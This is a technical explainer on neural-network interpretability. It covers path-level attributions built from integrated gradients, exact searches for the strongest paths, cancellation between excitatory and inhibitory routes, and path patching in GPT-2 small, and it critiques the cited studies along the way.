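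In a ReLU network, each of these derivatives is a connection's weight if the receiving neuron is on and zero if it is off. The contribution is therefore the change in the pixel, times the weights along the path, times the fraction of the straight line where every neuron in the path is on.

The network y = p − q, with p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − 1), outputs 2 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ goes from 0 to 2, so q is off for the first half and on for the second. The path from x₁ through q therefore contributes 2 × 1 × (−1) × ½ = −1. The simpler score for this path would be −2, with a separate bias term of +1.

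| Level | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | x₁ → p → y: 2; x₂ → p → y: 1; x₁ → q → y: −1 | 2 |
| Inputs | x₁: 1; x₂: 1 | 2 |
| Hidden neurons | p: 3; q: −1 | 2 |

Adding up the paths that start at one pixel gives that pixel's integrated gradients, by construction. Adding up the paths through one hidden neuron gives its *conductance*, which *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines as the part of the integrated gradients that passes through the neuron:

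∫₀¹ ∂y/∂aⱼ × daⱼ/dα dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the curve its activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. Khakzar and colleagues' NeuronIntGrad also integrates over a hidden layer, but shrinks the activations to zero in a straight line.

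The difference matters for dead neurons. In the flat function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the hidden neuron is dead at x = 2, so NeuronIntGrad gives it a score of zero. But along the line from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the neuron's activation falls from 1 to 0, which raises the output from 0 to 1. The neuron's conductance and the contribution of the only path are both 1. A path through a neuron that is dead at the input can therefore have a nonzero score, provided that the neuron was active at the baseline or somewhere along the line.

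They don't help with neuron b in the running example. Neuron b suppresses neuron v, which is off for every possible input, so both paths through v contribute zero with any baseline.

Liu and colleagues prove that if we divide any pathway's paths into groups that don't overlap, the groups' contributions add up to the pathway's contribution. As with the pathway gradient, computing a pathway's contribution takes only one backward pass at each step along the line, with the gradient set to zero at every neuron outside the pathway. One could use this method to measure how much of the output difference an effective path accounts for.

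Completeness doesn't make these the only possible path scores. Even for input scores, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique, although the paper gives sets of axioms that do single them out. Path scores also depend on how a network computes its function, whereas integrated gradients for pixels depend only on the function itself, a property that *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* points out. If we replace a neuron with two identical copies and halve their outgoing weights, the function and the pixel scores stay the same, but every path through the neuron becomes two paths that each contribute half as much. A route that the network implements with many similar neurons can therefore rank low even if it is important as a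 whole.

### A route for grammatical number

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is equivalent to one in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020). That paper used the formula to study how a language model chooses between "run" and "runs" after a phrase such as "the boys behind the tree". The model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory, the *cell state*, from each word to the next. Internal *gates* control what the network stores, keeps and passes on.

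They defined the output as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Their baseline was the same sentence, but with the numbers representing the subject set halfway between those for its singular and plural forms. The contributions therefore explain the effect of the subject being singular or plural, apart from the rest of its meaning. They treated each gate or state as a single unit to keep the number of paths manageable.

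The same path made the largest positive contribution in every type of sentence. It goes straight up to the model's second layer, enters the cell state there, and stays in it from word to word until the verb.

| Between subject and verb | Paths | Share of positive contribution, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
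| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

If all 41,561 paths contributed equally, each would contribute about 0.002%, so 3% is a very large share for one path. But the other paths still make up 97% of the positive contribution. Lu and colleagues conclude that these paths are insignificant overall compared with the main one. This could be right only if negative paths cancel most of that 97%, and Lu and colleagues don't report whether that happens.

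They also intervened on the model. When they held everything off the main path at its average value, the model chose the correct verb in 70% of sentences with a prepositional phrase and 69% of those that also had an adverb. This was below the full model's 87% and 96%, but above the 50% expected from guessing. When they instead averaged the two units through which the subject enters the main path, accuracy fell to 51% and 55%. The main path is clearly needed, although averaging these two units also blocks other paths that use them.

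Splitting the main path among the 650 neurons in the second layer's cell state showed that two, numbers 125 and 337, consistently contributed the most. An earlier ablation study of the same model had identified the same two. A noun between the subject and verb also uses this route. If it differs in number from the subject, it pushes the model towards the wrong verb form without reducing the subject's own contribution. The model's mistakes therefore seem to come from competition between the two nouns on this route rather than a failure to represent the subject's number.

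### Patterns of paths in BERT

The group next studied BERT, a *transformer*. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between words, while *skip connections* copy each word's representation forward and the network adds the heads' output to it. A sentence of about ten words has at least 10⁶ paths through the word representations, and at least 10¹¹ if heads and skip connections count as separate units.

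*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) scores *patterns*. A pattern is a list of units that a path must pass through in order, with any route allowed in between. The search starts with the shortest pattern, which contains only an input word and the output and so covers every path between them. It then adds one unit from each layer, starting with the first, and each time chooses the unit that gives the pattern the greatest influence.

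Like the effective path, this search can miss a strong path, because each choice depends on the sum of all the paths that remain open. To check the search, Lu and colleagues compared its results for 100 words with 1,000 random patterns per word. On a grammar task, the patterns of word representations it found were stronger than 999.96 of the 1,000 random patterns on average. This rules out a poor result, but the search may still have missed the strongest pattern, since at that rate about 40 in every million patterns would be stronger than the one it found.

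In the patterns that distinguish heads from skip connections, 75.4% of the units were skip connections. Information about the subject often stayed at the subject's position for most of the network, then moved to the verb's position through one head near the end. Methods that follow only attention weights would miss most of this route. On the grammar tasks, these patterns carried 14% to 21% of the positive influence in fewer than two millionths of the paths.

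Lu and colleagues also kept only the word-level patterns of the words that favoured the correct answer and set everything else to zero. The reduced model was right 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 52% to 60% for random patterns of the same size. It chose correctly between "himself" and "herself" 99% of the time, while the full model did so 73% of the time. This improvement is a reason for caution, because the test dropped the evidence against the correct answer, whereas a faithful account of the full model would also reproduce its mistakes.

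### Finding the strongest paths exactly

If path scores came from a single point on the straight line, a path's score would be a product and its logarithm a sum. A computer could then easily find the strongest path by working backward from the output and storing the best continuation for each neuron. Lu, Wang and colleagues pointed out that this method doesn't work when scores add up over many points. Suppose a neuron has three possible continuations to the output, and two steps approximate the line. The table gives the product of the derivatives along each continuation.

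| Continuation | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

There is no single best continuation to store, because the best one depends on when the earlier part of the path is active. If the earlier part is active only at step 1, A is best. If it is active only at step 2, B is best. If it is equally active at both steps, A, B and C average 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so C is best.

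Liu and colleagues solve this with a best-first search, which extends the most promising beginning of a path first. For each beginning, it computes an upper bound on the absolute contribution of any path that starts that way:

|C| ≤ Σₜ |vₜ| × Rₜ

Here vₜ is the product through step t, including the pixel change and that step's weight, and Rₜ is the largest absolute product of any continuation from that step. The search for the k strongest paths works as follows.

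1. Work backward from the output and compute Rₜ for every neuron and step. For neuron j, this is the largest value of |∂aₖ/∂aⱼ| × Rₜ(k) over the neurons k that j feeds.
2. Put one entry for each pixel in a queue, sorted by the upper bound.
3. Take the entry with the highest value and extend it by each neuron in the next layer. Put the extended entries back in the queue with their own bounds, or with their exact contributions if they have reached the output.
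4. Whenever a complete path comes to the top of the queue, return it. Stop after k paths.

On the nine-input network, x₉ enters the queue with a bound of 2 and every other pixel with a bound of 1, so the search extends x₉ first and immediately returns x₉ → q → y.

In the example with three continuations, suppose the beginning is equally active at both steps, so each vₜ is ½. The bound is ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3, but the best real path reaches only 2, because no path can follow A at one step and B at the other. If the queue also contains a complete path worth 2.5, the search has to extend this beginning first. It finds paths worth 1.5, 1.5 and 2, then returns the one worth 2.5. A loose bound therefore slows the search but doesn't change its result.

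The result is exact for the sum over the chosen steps, which only approximates the integral. Extending a queue entry divides its paths among the new entries, so exactly one entry covers each path that the search has not yet returned. No path's contribution can exceed the bound of its entry, so a complete path that reaches the top of the queue contributes at least as much as any path still in it. The search can therefore stop at any time, and the paths found so far are the strongest.

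In a digit classifier with twelve hidden layers of 128 neurons, Liu and colleagues found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. The search time grew roughly linearly with the width of the layers, faster than linearly with their number, and at most linearly with the number of paths requested. These timings all come from digit classifiers, and the search is not guaranteed to stay fast in other networks, where the bounds could become loose.

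Memory is the more immediate limit. The twelve-layer search needed up to 80 GB on a laptop with 36 GB, so the laptop had to compress data and move it to disk. A version that uses less memory reduced the queue from 3.7 million entries to about 200,000 in a smaller test, but it took 1.8 to 12 times as long across the networks tested.

For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the table of derivatives between one pair of layers would take 2.5 TB for an input of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Each token has 768 numbers per layer, which makes 786,432 units per layer and about 6 × 10¹¹ pairs. A 20-token prompt would need just under 1 GB per table, but the search needs a table for every pair of adjacent layers and every step. Liu and colleagues suggest computing derivatives only when the search needs them, which saves memory but takes longer. Treating each attention head as one unit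 would shorten the list of paths but make good bounds harder to compute.

An exact search justifies some of this extra work. Liu and colleagues also tried a *beam search*, which keeps the most important neurons or edges in each layer and combines them into paths. In a classifier with three hidden layers, a beam search over edges had to include about 100 times as many paths as requested before it covered the strongest ones. A search over neurons needed about 100 times as many paths as the search over edges. Layer-by-layer selection evidently misses strong paths in trained networks as well as in networks built to expose the problem.

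### Are paths a sparser explanation?

Liu and colleagues argue that a network's computation is far more concentrated in paths than in edges or neurons. They measured how many of the top paths, edges or neurons are needed to account for half the output difference in the digit reader, which has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The counts in the last column are calculated from the size of the network.

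| Unit | Share needed | Number this represents |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | under 0.1% | up to 1.6 million |
| Edges between two layers | about 1% | about 160 between hidden layers |
| Neurons in one layer | close to 10% | about 13 |

The paths are the sparsest by percentage but make by far the longest list. A person can examine 13 neurons but not a million paths. This comparison somewhat favors neurons, because the 13 neurons cover only one layer. But 13 neurons in each of the three hidden layers, together with all the pixels, define about 1.7 million paths, so 39 neurons can specify a pathway of the same size. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of the output such a pathway would cover. That figure would show what choosing individual paths adds.

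Paths can also look sparser than neurons without providing more information, because the fraction of neurons that contribute multiplies from layer to layer. If half the neurons in each of three layers contributed nothing and all paths through the remaining neurons contributed equally, an eighth of the paths would account for the whole output, but a list of the contributing neurons would describe the network just as well.

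When some paths contribute negatively, the selected paths can reach half the output difference without representing half of what the network did. For example, if three paths contribute 5, 1 and −5, the output difference is 1, but the first path alone contributes 5.

A second result supports the claim better. Liu and colleagues took one neuron in the first hidden layer and tried to reproduce its pattern of contributions to the ten outputs, across images of every class, using only some of its paths or only some of the later neurons. The fraction of paths they needed to reach an average cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of neurons. The neuron has 16,384 paths to each output, and the next two layers have 128 neurons each, so the researchers needed roughly as many paths as neurons. A list of paths is more useful than a list of neurons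 of the same length because it also shows how the neurons connect.

Paths are even easier to interpret when the units are larger. In Liu and colleagues' model of the mouse retina, each of the two hidden layers has 16 channels, so only 256 paths lead to each output cell. They calculated one cell's *receptive field*, the pattern of light and dark that drives it, at the moment it fired most strongly. The patterns from just three paths, added together, had a correlation of 0.95 with the whole field.

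### The choice of baseline and steps

A path's contribution is measured relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the ranking. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,012 images of the digit 3, using the 16,384 paths from the same first-layer neuron to the output for 3. They compared a black baseline with a grey image, a white image and the average of all digits. The top 10, 100 and 1,000 paths under each alternative generally had more than 80% overlap with those under the black baseline.

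On most images, nearly all the paths also kept their sign, but on a few, nearly all of them changed sign together. They changed together because every path from a neuron includes the change in that neuron's activation as a factor. Suppose the activation is 1 on the black baseline, 2 on the image and 3 on the grey baseline. It rises from black to the image but falls from grey to the image, so the contributions have opposite signs. Both results are correct, but one explains the change from black and the other explains the change from grey.

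These tests leave out nearly half the images, on which the neuron was inactive along the whole line and every path scored zero. A more important limitation is that the paths start at a hidden neuron and so combine all the pixels. The baseline matters much more for paths that start at single pixels. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so every path from the background of a digit scores zero. This makes a black baseline a poor choice for studying how the network uses the empty space inside a 0. With a white baseline, every path from a fully white pixel scores zero instead, so only paths that start at grey pixels can have nonzero scores with both baselines.

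The number of steps is easier to choose because one can increase it until the scores stop changing. On the digits, the top paths found with 64 steps overlapped by more than 90% with those found with 512 steps for the vast majority of images. For a vision transformer on images of pill bottles, the sum of the contributions differed from the true output difference by 1.8% with 128 steps and 0.2% with 512. Errors in separate paths can cancel, so a small total error doesn't guarantee that each path's score is accurate. Liu and colleagues therefore also checked individual paths on the digits, where the errors at 64 steps were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution.

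### One neuron per layer in a vision transformer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, jointly score a path made of one neuron from each layer of an image-classifying transformer. The neurons come from the *feed-forward network*, the part of each layer that processes each image patch separately after the attention heads. They chose this method because scoring neurons one at a time had given nearly opposite results for two very similar models, with the important neurons concentrated at different depths.

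The joint score increases all the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values. Writing wₙ for those values, it is

Σₙ wₙ × ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αw)/∂wₗ dα

Ordinary integrated gradients multiply each neuron's value by its own gradient. This formula multiplies it by the sum of the gradients of all the chosen neurons, so the scores no longer add up to the output difference. Suppose one neuron has a value of 10 and no effect on the output, and another has a value of 1 and a gradient of 1. Together they change the output by 1, but their joint score is (10 + 1) × (0 + 1) = 11, because the first neuron's value is multiplied by the second neuron's gradient.

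The formula is also poorly suited to measuring a path. It sets every chosen neuron to a given value, so a change in the first neuron can't affect the second. The score counts the effects that bypass the other chosen neurons. It leaves out the influence that passes from each neuron to the next, which Liu and colleagues' formula measures.

The search starts in the first layer and adds the neuron that most increases the joint score, so it may not find the best set. Wang, Liu and colleagues then set the chosen neurons to zero and measured the change in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points. They compared this change with the results for the most active neuron in each layer and for their own version of influence patterns.

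| Model | Most active | Influence pattern | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

Three of these models have twelve layers of 3,072 such neurons, so a drop of 26.5 points from removing twelve neurons is striking. The joint score clearly identifies influential neurons, but it has an advantage over both alternatives because it selects neurons that support the correct class. The most active neurons need not support any class, and the formula given for the influence patterns stops at the last chosen neuron, before the class score. A fairer comparison would choose the neuron in each layer with the highest ordinary integrated gradients score for the correct class. Wang, Liu and colleagues computed such scores for their preliminary study but left them out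 of this comparison.

When they tested which neurons are sufficient, the search's advantage over choosing the most active neurons nearly disappeared. For each class, they kept the five neurons per layer that the search had chosen most often on 40 images, set all the other feed-forward neurons to zero, and classified ten new images of the same class. Accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 53.2% with the most active neurons.

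## What path scores show that neuron scores do not

Scoring paths takes more computation than scoring neurons, so it has to reveal something worth the cost. Liu and colleagues argue that it reveals *cancellation*, where a neuron raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. Their smallest example is a network that computes

d = a + b − ab

The inputs a and b connect directly to the output d. They also feed a middle neuron c, which multiplies them and passes the product to d with a weight of −1. If each input is either 0 or 2, this network computes an exclusive-or, because d is 2 when exactly one input is 2 and 0 otherwise.

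With a baseline of zero, the direct paths contribute a and b. On the path a → c → d, the slope of c with respect to a is the current value of b. This value rises from 0 to its full value along the straight line from the baseline, so it averages b/2. The path therefore contributes a × b/2 × (−1) = −ab/2, and the path b → c → d contributes the same amount.

| Path | Contribution | At a = b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
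| a → d | a | 2 |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | −2 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | −2 |
| b → d | b | 2 |
| Sum | a + b − ab | 0 |

The integrated gradients score of a is the sum of its two path scores, a and −ab/2, so it is zero whenever b = 2. At a = b = 2, both inputs score zero, as they do at a = b = 0. The path scores distinguish the two cases, because the paths from a contribute 2 and −2 at (2, 2), while every path contributes zero at (0, 0).

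Other neuron scores capture part of this. The middle neuron c contributes −4, so something is holding the output down. Setting a to zero raises d from 0 to 2, so a's ablation score is −2. But neither number shows that a both raises and lowers the output.

Path contributions can mislead too. When b = 1, the output is a + 1 − a = 1, so the effects of changing a through its two routes cancel exactly. But the contributions of those routes are a and −a/2, which don't cancel, because they add up the changes along the whole line from the baseline, and b is below 1 until the end of that line. Whether a neuron's contributions cancel is therefore not a reliable test of whether the neuron makes a difference.

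### An active neuron that contributes almost nothing

Liu and colleagues looked for cancellation in their digit reader by searching the first hidden layer for a neuron that was often active and usually important, but whose activity did not reliably indicate its contribution. They chose neuron 13, which is strongly active on images of 3 but contributes almost nothing to the output for 3. On images of other digits, it consistently lowers the output for 3.

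The paths from this neuron might all be weak on images of 3, perhaps because later neurons stay below their thresholds, or they might be strong and cancel out. To find out, Liu and colleagues computed the contributions of all 16,384 paths from neuron 13 to the output for 3. The paths were strong, with positive and negative totals similar in size to those for the output for 9, which the neuron raises a good deal, and the output for 8, which it lowers a good deal. The totals also changed little when the researchers replaced the black baseline with a grey, white or average image.

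Scores for the 128 edges from neuron 13 to the second hidden layer would have been enough to choose between the two explanations, though, even without path scores. On images of 3, the contributions of those edges already cancel almost perfectly.

The full paths help to locate cancellation in later layers. Some second-layer neurons pass on almost no net effect from neuron 13, either because strong paths through different third-layer neurons offset each other or because all the paths are weak. An edge score is close to zero in both cases.

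### How much of the cancellation is a finding?

To find out whether neuron 13 is unusual, Liu and colleagues measured cancellation as gross contribution divided by net contribution. If P is the total of the positive contributions and N is the size of the negative total, this is

(P + N) / |P − N|

The measure of cancellation is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign, and 9 if they are 5 and −4. Liu and colleagues computed it for every neuron in the first hidden layer, using images of each digit and each of the ten outputs. This gave 12,400 cases in which the neuron made any contribution. They split each neuron's contribution first into its 128 edges and then into its 16,384 paths. Cancellation was roughly three times as large over paths as over edges, and the results were nearly the same for three networks trained from different random starting points.

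Arithmetic guarantees the direction of this result, so only its size, a factor of three, is an empirical finding. For any two numbers, |p + q| ≤ |p| + |q|, so splitting an edge's contribution into paths cannot lower the gross total. Completeness keeps the net total the same. Cancellation over paths must therefore be at least as large as cancellation over edges in any network, trained or untrained.

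A factor of three means substantial cancellation, but a rough calculation suggests it is much less than chance would produce. Each edge splits into 128 paths. If all of them had the same sign, the gross total would equal the size of the edge's contribution. If they were equally strong and their signs were random, they would add up on average to only about 9 times the size of a single path, so the gross total would be about 14 times the edge's contribution. (Real paths differ in strength and many are zero, which would lower this figure.) With a factor of three, for every two units of contribution in the direction of the edge's net effect, about one unit goes the other way.

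Liu and colleagues compared only trained networks. An untrained network also has positive and negative weights, so measuring the cancellation in one would show how much of it comes from training.

The measure has other weaknesses. A neuron with contributions of 0.0011 and −0.001 has a cancellation of 21, although it does almost nothing. The result also depends on the size of the units, so a figure for single neurons isn't comparable with one for whole channels. And adding two identical neurons to any network, with outgoing weights of 100 and −100, would never change the output but could make the gross total very large.

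Such a pair would cancel on every input, so it would not help explain the network's decisions. Cancellation is more interesting when it depends on the input, as it does in the retina's response to motion. Neuron 13 shows this kind of cancellation, because its effect on the output for 3 disappears on images of 3 and returns on other digits.

### Excitation and inhibition in a model retina

The model of the mouse retina is a better test because biologists already know something about the cells. Liu and colleagues trained it to predict how 36 *ganglion cells*, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, respond to natural movies. The channels along its 256 paths represent cell types, and each path's score is a sum over all positions in the image.

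In this model, the gross contribution of the paths exceeds the net contribution by a median factor of 6.2, with a range of 2.7 to 12.8 across the 36 cells. Inhibitory paths supply 45% of the gross total. These figures use the average image as the baseline. The median factor was 8.2 with a grey baseline and 6.4 with a black one, so contributions cancel substantially with all three.

Three paths reproduce one cell's receptive field with a correlation of 0.95, but that cell has a factor of only 3.0. This is near the bottom of the range, so other cells may need more paths.

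For the same cell, the strongest inhibitory paths run through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones, and they become active just as the excitatory paths peak. Liu and colleagues conclude that inhibition shapes each burst of firing rather than constantly suppressing the cell. Scores for single channels couldn't show where the two kinds of path meet, because each score combines the excitation and inhibition that pass through a channel.

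Liu and colleagues also tested whether path contributions distinguish *ON* cells, which fire when light increases, from *OFF* cells, which fire when it decreases. For each cell, they extracted the main pattern in which its 256 path contributions vary over time. The average similarity of these patterns was 0.35 between cells of the same type and 0.18 between cells of different types, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Liu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for channel scores, which might separate the types just as well.

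A second model with a different random start gave nearly the same results for the main cell, including a cancellation factor of 3.1, so the results aren't an accident of one training run. But they describe the model, which is only a moderately good copy of the retina. The median correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses was 0.42, or 0.60 after a correction for noise in the recordings. Experiments on the cells themselves are needed to show whether inhibition works the same way in a living retina.

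### Pairs of attention heads

Liu and colleagues also examined ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 attention heads per layer. For two layers, they sorted all the paths by whether they used a head or the skip connection in each layer. Taking one head from each layer gives 144 possible pairs, and a pair's score covers every path that uses both heads.

For images of pill bottles, most of the contribution through layers 3 and 9 came from paths that used a head in one layer and the skip connection in the other. Pairs of heads had a small net effect, made up of positive and negative contributions that single-layer scores had merged. For layers 1 and 5, the pairs also had positive and negative totals of similar size in the other three classes tested (mailbags, tape players and convertibles). The same pairs made the largest contributions in all four classes, so some of this activity may not be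 specific to any class.

Liu and colleagues report that the main patterns of pair contributions change sign from one image to another. They found these patterns using principal component analysis, which describes how each image differs from the average. The strength of any such pattern must therefore be positive on some images and negative on others, even if every pair's own contribution always keeps the same sign. This makes the sign changes weaker evidence than they seem. Liu and colleagues also don't claim to know what the pairs of heads do, so their results show that pairs can cancel in a transformer but don't yet explain a decision.

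### When neuron scores are enough

The advantages of neuron attribution are that it gives a readable list and can be complete, as conductance is. To score a group of neurons in one layer, we can add up their conductances, as *How Important Is a Neuron?* does. The first implementation of conductance needed custom gradient code and scaled badly, but Shrikumar and colleagues fixed this by using standard operations.

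Neuron scores can be enough to show which units matter, even in a large language model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They scored the feed-forward neurons with a single backward pass that treated the network's nonlinear operations as linear. Keeping about 200 neurons, counted separately at each word position, and holding the other feed-forward neurons at their averages preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes similar findings for arithmetic, where small sets of neurons carry out simple rules such as checking whether a number falls within a given range.

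Only attention heads move information between words, so a list of 200 feed-forward neurons doesn't show how information about the subject reaches the verb. Arora and colleagues therefore also compute the strength of the connections between neurons.

Neuron methods can also handle some kinds of cancellation. One fast method for language models uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a component took its value from another input. The estimate can be far too small if the component's direct effect on the output offsets its effects through later layers. *AtP* (2024) reduces this problem by setting the gradient to zero at a later layer, which disrupts the cancellation. Two of the worst misses this corrected were components whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. This supports the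 claim that cancellation hides components, but also shows that a method can find them without scoring every path.

*RevealCancel*, a rule from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), is another remedy, and it works on the running example, where path contributions failed. It separates a neuron's positive and negative inputs, measures the effect of each group with and without the other, and averages the two results. The neuron v = ReLU(a − 2b) receives 1 from a and −2 from b. Without b, adding a raises v from 0 to 1. With b present, adding a changes nothing, so a gets 0.5. By the same reasoning, b gets −0.5. After adding a's contribution of 1 through u, the scores are 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b, the same as their Shapley values. Here a neuron score reveals inhibition that the path scores miss. However, the rule can also give credit to noise that never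 gets past a neuron's threshold.

Conversely, a large score for one path doesn't establish that the component at its start matters overall, because later components can cancel its effect. To know that, we still need a score for the component as a whole. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, identified 45 components with large direct effects on the output. The researchers considered removing those with low total effects from the list, but decided against it because the total effects varied too much across 1,024 prompts.

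### Contribution decomposition

The strongest alternative at the neuron level looks for groups of neurons that act together. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces this method, CODEC, which works on one layer at a time. Several of these researchers also worked on the path method. For an image classifier, CODEC has four steps.

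1. Run the network on many images and compute each neuron's contribution to the highest class score. The standard version uses integrated gradients with 10 steps.
2. Add up the contributions within each channel, so that every image has one number per channel. Set negative totals to zero.
3. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that has to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few reusable patterns. Each pattern, or *mode*, is a list of channels with weights.
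4. Trace a mode back to the pixels to see which parts of an image it uses.

Writing c for an image's list of contributions, the third step approximates it as

c ≈ Dz

Each column of D is one mode, and z holds the strength of each mode on this image. A threshold sets most entries of z to zero. Training doesn't use class labels. In ResNet-50, the modes accounted for 85% of the variation in contributions on average across the layers.

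The basic contributions already differ from activations. On any one image, they come from fewer channels, because many active channels have little effect on the decision. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions in some parts of the image also tend to have large negative ones in others. This tendency weakens in layers closer to the output.

The main test is whether the modes can be used to control the network. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode whose strength best predicted that class, then removed its most heavily weighted channels or kept only those. For the black widow spider they used two modes, and removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows with little effect on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Results were similar for dogs as a group, although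 ImageNet has no single class for dogs.

Modes learned from activations did worse in both tests and needed more channels to wipe out a class. This is good evidence that contributions are a better starting point than activations. It is less clear whether the autoencoder is necessary. A simpler method would average the contributions over all images of a class and select the highest-scoring channels. Melander and colleagues don't report how well that would do in the removal test.

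The effects were weaker in a vision transformer. Removing the whole feed-forward part of one layer lowers accuracy by only about 10%, because the skip connections carry information past it, so removing a few of its neurons can't do much. But this experiment gives the clearest reason to measure contributions. In the representations that leave each layer, the activation modes predicted the class better than the contribution modes did. Yet removing activation modes in the later layers hurt performance on other classes more than on the intended one, so the activity there indicated the class without helping the network recognize it.

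CODEC is also practical for large numbers of images. Scoring 16 layers of ResNet-50 on 50,000 images took 4.1 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours with a version of gradient times activation. Training an autoencoder took a few minutes per layer. For Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, the faster score took 0.7 seconds for a text of 128 tokens, and integrated gradients took about 8 seconds. The Gemma-3n timings cover only the scores, because Melander and colleagues leave training autoencoders on language models to future work.

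In the retina, CODEC can find channels that drive a ganglion cell together, but it can't show which first-layer channel acts through which second-layer channel, because each mode belongs to a single layer. It also leaves out most of the cancellation that motivates path scores. Its second step removes every channel with a negative total, and a channel that contributes 5 at one place in the image and −5 at another has a total of zero. A neuron like number 13 in the digit reader would be missing from the modes for images of 3, even if its separate paths were strong.

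## Intervening on paths in transformers

Researchers who study language models usually trace paths by intervening. They change the information on one path, hold the others fixed and measure how the output changes. The paths normally run between whole attention heads and feed-forward networks, because a transformer's parts connect differently from the neurons in the digit reader.

### The residual stream

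GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feed-forward network, which language-model researchers usually call an *MLP layer*. For every token, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers, the *residual stream*, which starts as a representation of the token and its position. In each layer the heads read the stream and add their outputs to it, and then the MLP layer does the same:

new stream = old stream + outputs of the 12 heads + output of the MLP layer

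After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token.

Because components add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, a head in layer 2 feeds every later component directly. A path in a transformer is therefore a chain of components that can skip layers. In each layer, it can go through one of the 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or not, which makes 13 × 2 = 26 options. Over 12 layers there are 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths, even if we ignore which token each step belongs to.

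An attention head receives information through *queries*, *keys* and *values*. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, called the *attention pattern*. It then adds up those tokens' values in proportion to the weights. An earlier component can therefore change where the head attends, through the query or the keys, or what it copies, through the values.

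### Path patching on a pair of sentences

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of them.

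Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets it right only about 80% of the time, presumably because that paper's scoring requires the correct name to outrank every other word, not just the other name.

To find the paths that produce the answer, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which gives chosen paths the values they have on another input while all other paths keep their original values. The other input is a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The third name doesn't repeat either of the first two, so nothing in the sentence singles out the answer.

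Take head 9.9, which is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. Its direct effect on the output takes five steps to measure.

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Prepare a run on the Mary sentence in which head 9.9 has its output from the Anna sentence and every other head keeps its output from the Mary sentence.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLP layers recompute.
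4. Save the value that arrives at the *receiver*, here the final residual stream.
5. Run the Mary sentence once more with the receiver set to the saved value, and see how much the logit difference has changed.

Ordinary *activation patching* would replace the output of head 9.9 and let all later heads recompute. That gives the total effect, including the *indirect effects* through other heads. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks those routes and leaves the *direct effect*.

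A head's direct effect on the output can differ greatly from its total effect. Suppose a head writes h to the residual stream, a later head writes −0.8h, and the output is their sum. If h is 1 on the first sentence and 0 on the second, the output on the first sentence is 0.2. Patching in the first head's value from the second sentence and recomputing the later head lowers the output to 0. If we hold the later head at −0.8, the same patch lowers the output to −0.8, so the direct effect is five times the total effect. Patching only the path through the later head raises the output to 1.

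For each head, Wang and colleagues averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 sentence pairs. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so the researchers called them *name movers*. The other two lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

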